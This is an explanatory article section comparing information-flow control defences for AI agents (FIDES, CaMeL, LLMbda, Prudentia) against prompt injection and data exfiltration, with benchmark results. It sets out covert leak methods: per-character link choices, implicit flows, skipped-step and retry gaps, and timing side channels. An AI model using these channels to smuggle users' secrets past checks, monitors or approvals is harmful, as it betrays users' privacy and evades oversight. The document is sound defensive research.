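*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which a planning model chooses one action at a time and doesn't need a complete plan in advance. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then have an email that it hasn't read sent to a colleague.

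When the model needs information from a variable, it can either inspect the variable directly or have an isolated model extract an answer from it. Direct inspection adds the variable's labels to the context, which restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context with trusted inputs. An action that sends data out must pass the check on readers. Companies can require either or both for each tool.

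The labels can also record how much information an answer can hold. A policy might let the planner see a yes-or-no answer to whether a stranger's email contains a meeting request, because one bit is too little to carry a hostile instruction. Allowing such answers is riskier with private data, because one bit may be enough to reveal the whole secret. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests.

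### Results on security and completed tasks

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o and, after removing misjudged cases, counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. Using FIDES without policy checks reduced the number to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero.

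With no attack, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The ordinary agent with the same checks completed only 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Many of the failures were intentional. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

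Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 66 of 96 runs without policy checks and 36 with them. Among the attack runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 with them. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include. The policy checks improved security slightly on this benchmark but cut completed runs by almost half. Because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, these results may understate how much the checks would help against an attacker who targets the data in a planned action.

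In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents using five models, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL without additional policies. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark could not measure how much protection CaMeL adds to that model. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work.

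The remaining successful attacks occurred when one agent included a stranger's text in its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned accordingly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded.

On a different benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the share fell by 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data lowered it by less than one further point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the task turned out to need another step after the agent had fixed its plan.

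### A link that depends on a private letter

Suppose an agent has 36 fixed links, each standing for a different character, and knows one private letter. It opens the link for that letter. The link existed before the conversation and contains nothing private, so its label allows anyone to read it. The request passes the check on readers, and the site's owner learns the letter by seeing which link was opened.

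Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because the letter affects which action happens without being copied into it. Copying the letter into an address would be an explicit flow. To catch an implicit flow, the system also has to track c, the information that determined whether the action happened. The check becomes

R ⊆ readers(d) ∩ readers(c).

Anyone may read the link, d, but only the user may read the letter, c. The site's owner may not read the letter, so the system blocks the request.

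FIDES catches this leak when the planning model reads the letter and then writes out a link. It labels everything the model writes according to what the model has read, so it labels the link private. But the model can instead name a variable that already contains the link. The link then keeps its public label, even though the model's choice depended on the letter.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may learn limited information from the agent's decisions. They considered a rule against this too restrictive, because it would roughly mean banning every action outsiders can observe once the agent has read something private. The policy on trusted actions could still block a planted instruction that the planner has read, if the company counts opening a web page as consequential. But the agent would then need the user's approval to follow links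 after reading an untrusted page.

CaMeL has a strict mode that does track such choices, according to *PolicySniff* (2026). Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an outsider a fixed message only if the user's bank balance exceeds a certain amount. The message contains no figures, but CaMeL blocks it because the decision to send it depended on the balance. For the same reason, CaMeL would block a program that opened a different link for each private letter.

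The strict check would also block choices that users want, such as opening the local weather forecast when the user's home town is private. The system then has to refuse, ask the user or rely on an exception written in advance. Garby and colleagues' results show the combined drawbacks of CaMeL's policy checks, not those of this check alone.

### Skipped steps and repeated attempts

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking of choices can miss information revealed by a step that a program skips. Suppose a value starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if a private condition is true. If the program skips the change, CaMeL does not mark the value as private, although the unchanged "yes" reveals that the condition was false. A later request that depends on the value can then pass the check. Researchers have known of this problem since the 1970s.

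The other gap arises when CaMeL retries a failed program, because the software that manages retries is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. At that rate, a random twelve-character password would leak in 79 attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoided this gap by not retrying failed programs, but their system still has the gap involving skipped steps.

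These gaps would be harder to exploit than ZombieAgent's links, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before the agent reads hostile text. But that text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. If two branches open different sites, the text may determine which site receives a request.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. It labels every value and the conversation with the model, and stops a private condition from changing a public conversation. Using a proof checker, they proved that private inputs cannot affect public results, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent first tests its program on artificial data, so failed attempts reveal nothing about the real data.

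The agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. This completion rate depends partly on a feature that lets the planner declare in advance which outside data it will trust. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the feature reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both exploited this feature by replacing a file that the user had told the agent to follow.

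Controlling an agent's actions does not close every covert channel either. *PolicySniff* studies an observer who shares a graphics processor with the agent and times their own work to infer something about the agent's state, which does not require the agent to make any request.

### From research to products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a developer toolkit, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the toolkit automatically carries labels from one tool call to the next. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line program and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

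Developers still have to label their data sources correctly and decide who may receive what. Willison is nervous about leaving such policies to users, because he finds cloud services' permission settings hard to understand even after two decades in application security.

Labels are also harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents. It restricts how the planner can use the quarantined model, rather than adding policies on data.

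### Limits on requests and comparisons between them

A company that doesn't track labels can still limit how many requests an agent makes. This only works if the company also forbids the agent from constructing its own web addresses, because a single address can hold thousands of bytes.

Suppose an agent can open ten pages per session, each chosen from 36 fixed links. Leaking a random twelve-character password would take sixteen requests, or two sessions. But an attacker who prepares 234 links instead of 36 can leak it in ten requests, and one who has planted instructions in the agent's memory can continue in the next session. A limit per user and per day is therefore safer than a limit per session, although it would also interrupt people who do a lot of research.

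Comparing requests with each other works best on large leaks. An attacker can spread sixteen visits over several sites, and a single visit has no pattern to detect.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes a monitor that alters an agent's outgoing text, images and audio to destroy hidden data. It measures how much information a set of hostile encoding methods can still get through, which is more useful than counting the known secrets caught. But altering content does not help against per-character links, because the monitor cannot change a link without sending the agent to the wrong page.

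### Asking the user

Requiring the user's approval can stop a leak of any size if the user understands the request. But with per-character links, the user sees only a harmless-looking address. A system that tracks choices could also tell the user that the agent chose this link because of a letter in the user's password.

If users approved links at the 93% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code, and each decision were independent, they would approve all sixteen links needed to leak a password 31% of the time, and the single link needed to leak a yes-or-no fact 93% of the time. Sixteen odd links might make users more suspicious than this calculation allows for, but one link would give them little reason to be.

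In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to reduce how often the user must approve an agent's actions. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can choose steps that need no approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving each job.

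On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available. The researchers deliberately had users approve each release of private data separately instead of giving general approval, because whether it is appropriate to share a document depends on who will receive it.

### The same defences against secrets of different sizes

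The table compares the measures for an 8,000-byte document, a random twelve-character password and a yes-or-no fact, assuming the attacker has 36 links for each choice and can see every live request.

| Measure | Document | Password | Yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building addresses | About 12,400 requests | 16 requests | 1 request |
| The same ban, with ten requests per session | About 1,240 sessions | 2 sessions | 1 request |
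| Comparing requests | Easy to notice | May look like research | Nothing to compare |
| Asking about each link | Thousands of questions | 16 questions | 1 question about a harmless-looking link |
| Browsing only stored copies | No request reaches the attacker | No request reaches the attacker | No request reaches the attacker |
| Tracking copied data only | Stops copying, but not every choice among links | Stops copying, but not every choice among links | May miss the choice |
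| Tracking choices as well | Blocked, apart from gaps in the tracking | Blocked, apart from gaps in the tracking | Blocked, apart from gaps in the tracking |

### Cheap filters and strict designs

The case for filters is strongest when the private data is a document. If an attacker has 36 links, OpenAI's ban on altering addresses cuts the amount of data that one request can carry by a factor of about 9,000. Developers can add such a rule to an existing agent without labelling any data, and users may hardly notice it. But the rule does little to protect a password, and it doesn't protect a yes-or-no fact at all.

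The main objection to strict designs is that people will not use an agent that fails at half of its tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider the usual comparison unfair because benchmarks let an undefended agent take any action without approval, while real products often ask first. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks before using any tool that does more than read. Compared with an agent that asks about every consequential action, even basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

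This argument is convincing for programming agents and office assistants that already ask for approval often. It is weaker for a chatbot that normally opens web pages without asking, since its users would notice only the new interruptions. Labels can limit these interruptions to tasks that involve private data. An agent could browse the live web freely as long as it has read only public pages and switch to stored copies once it opens the user's email.
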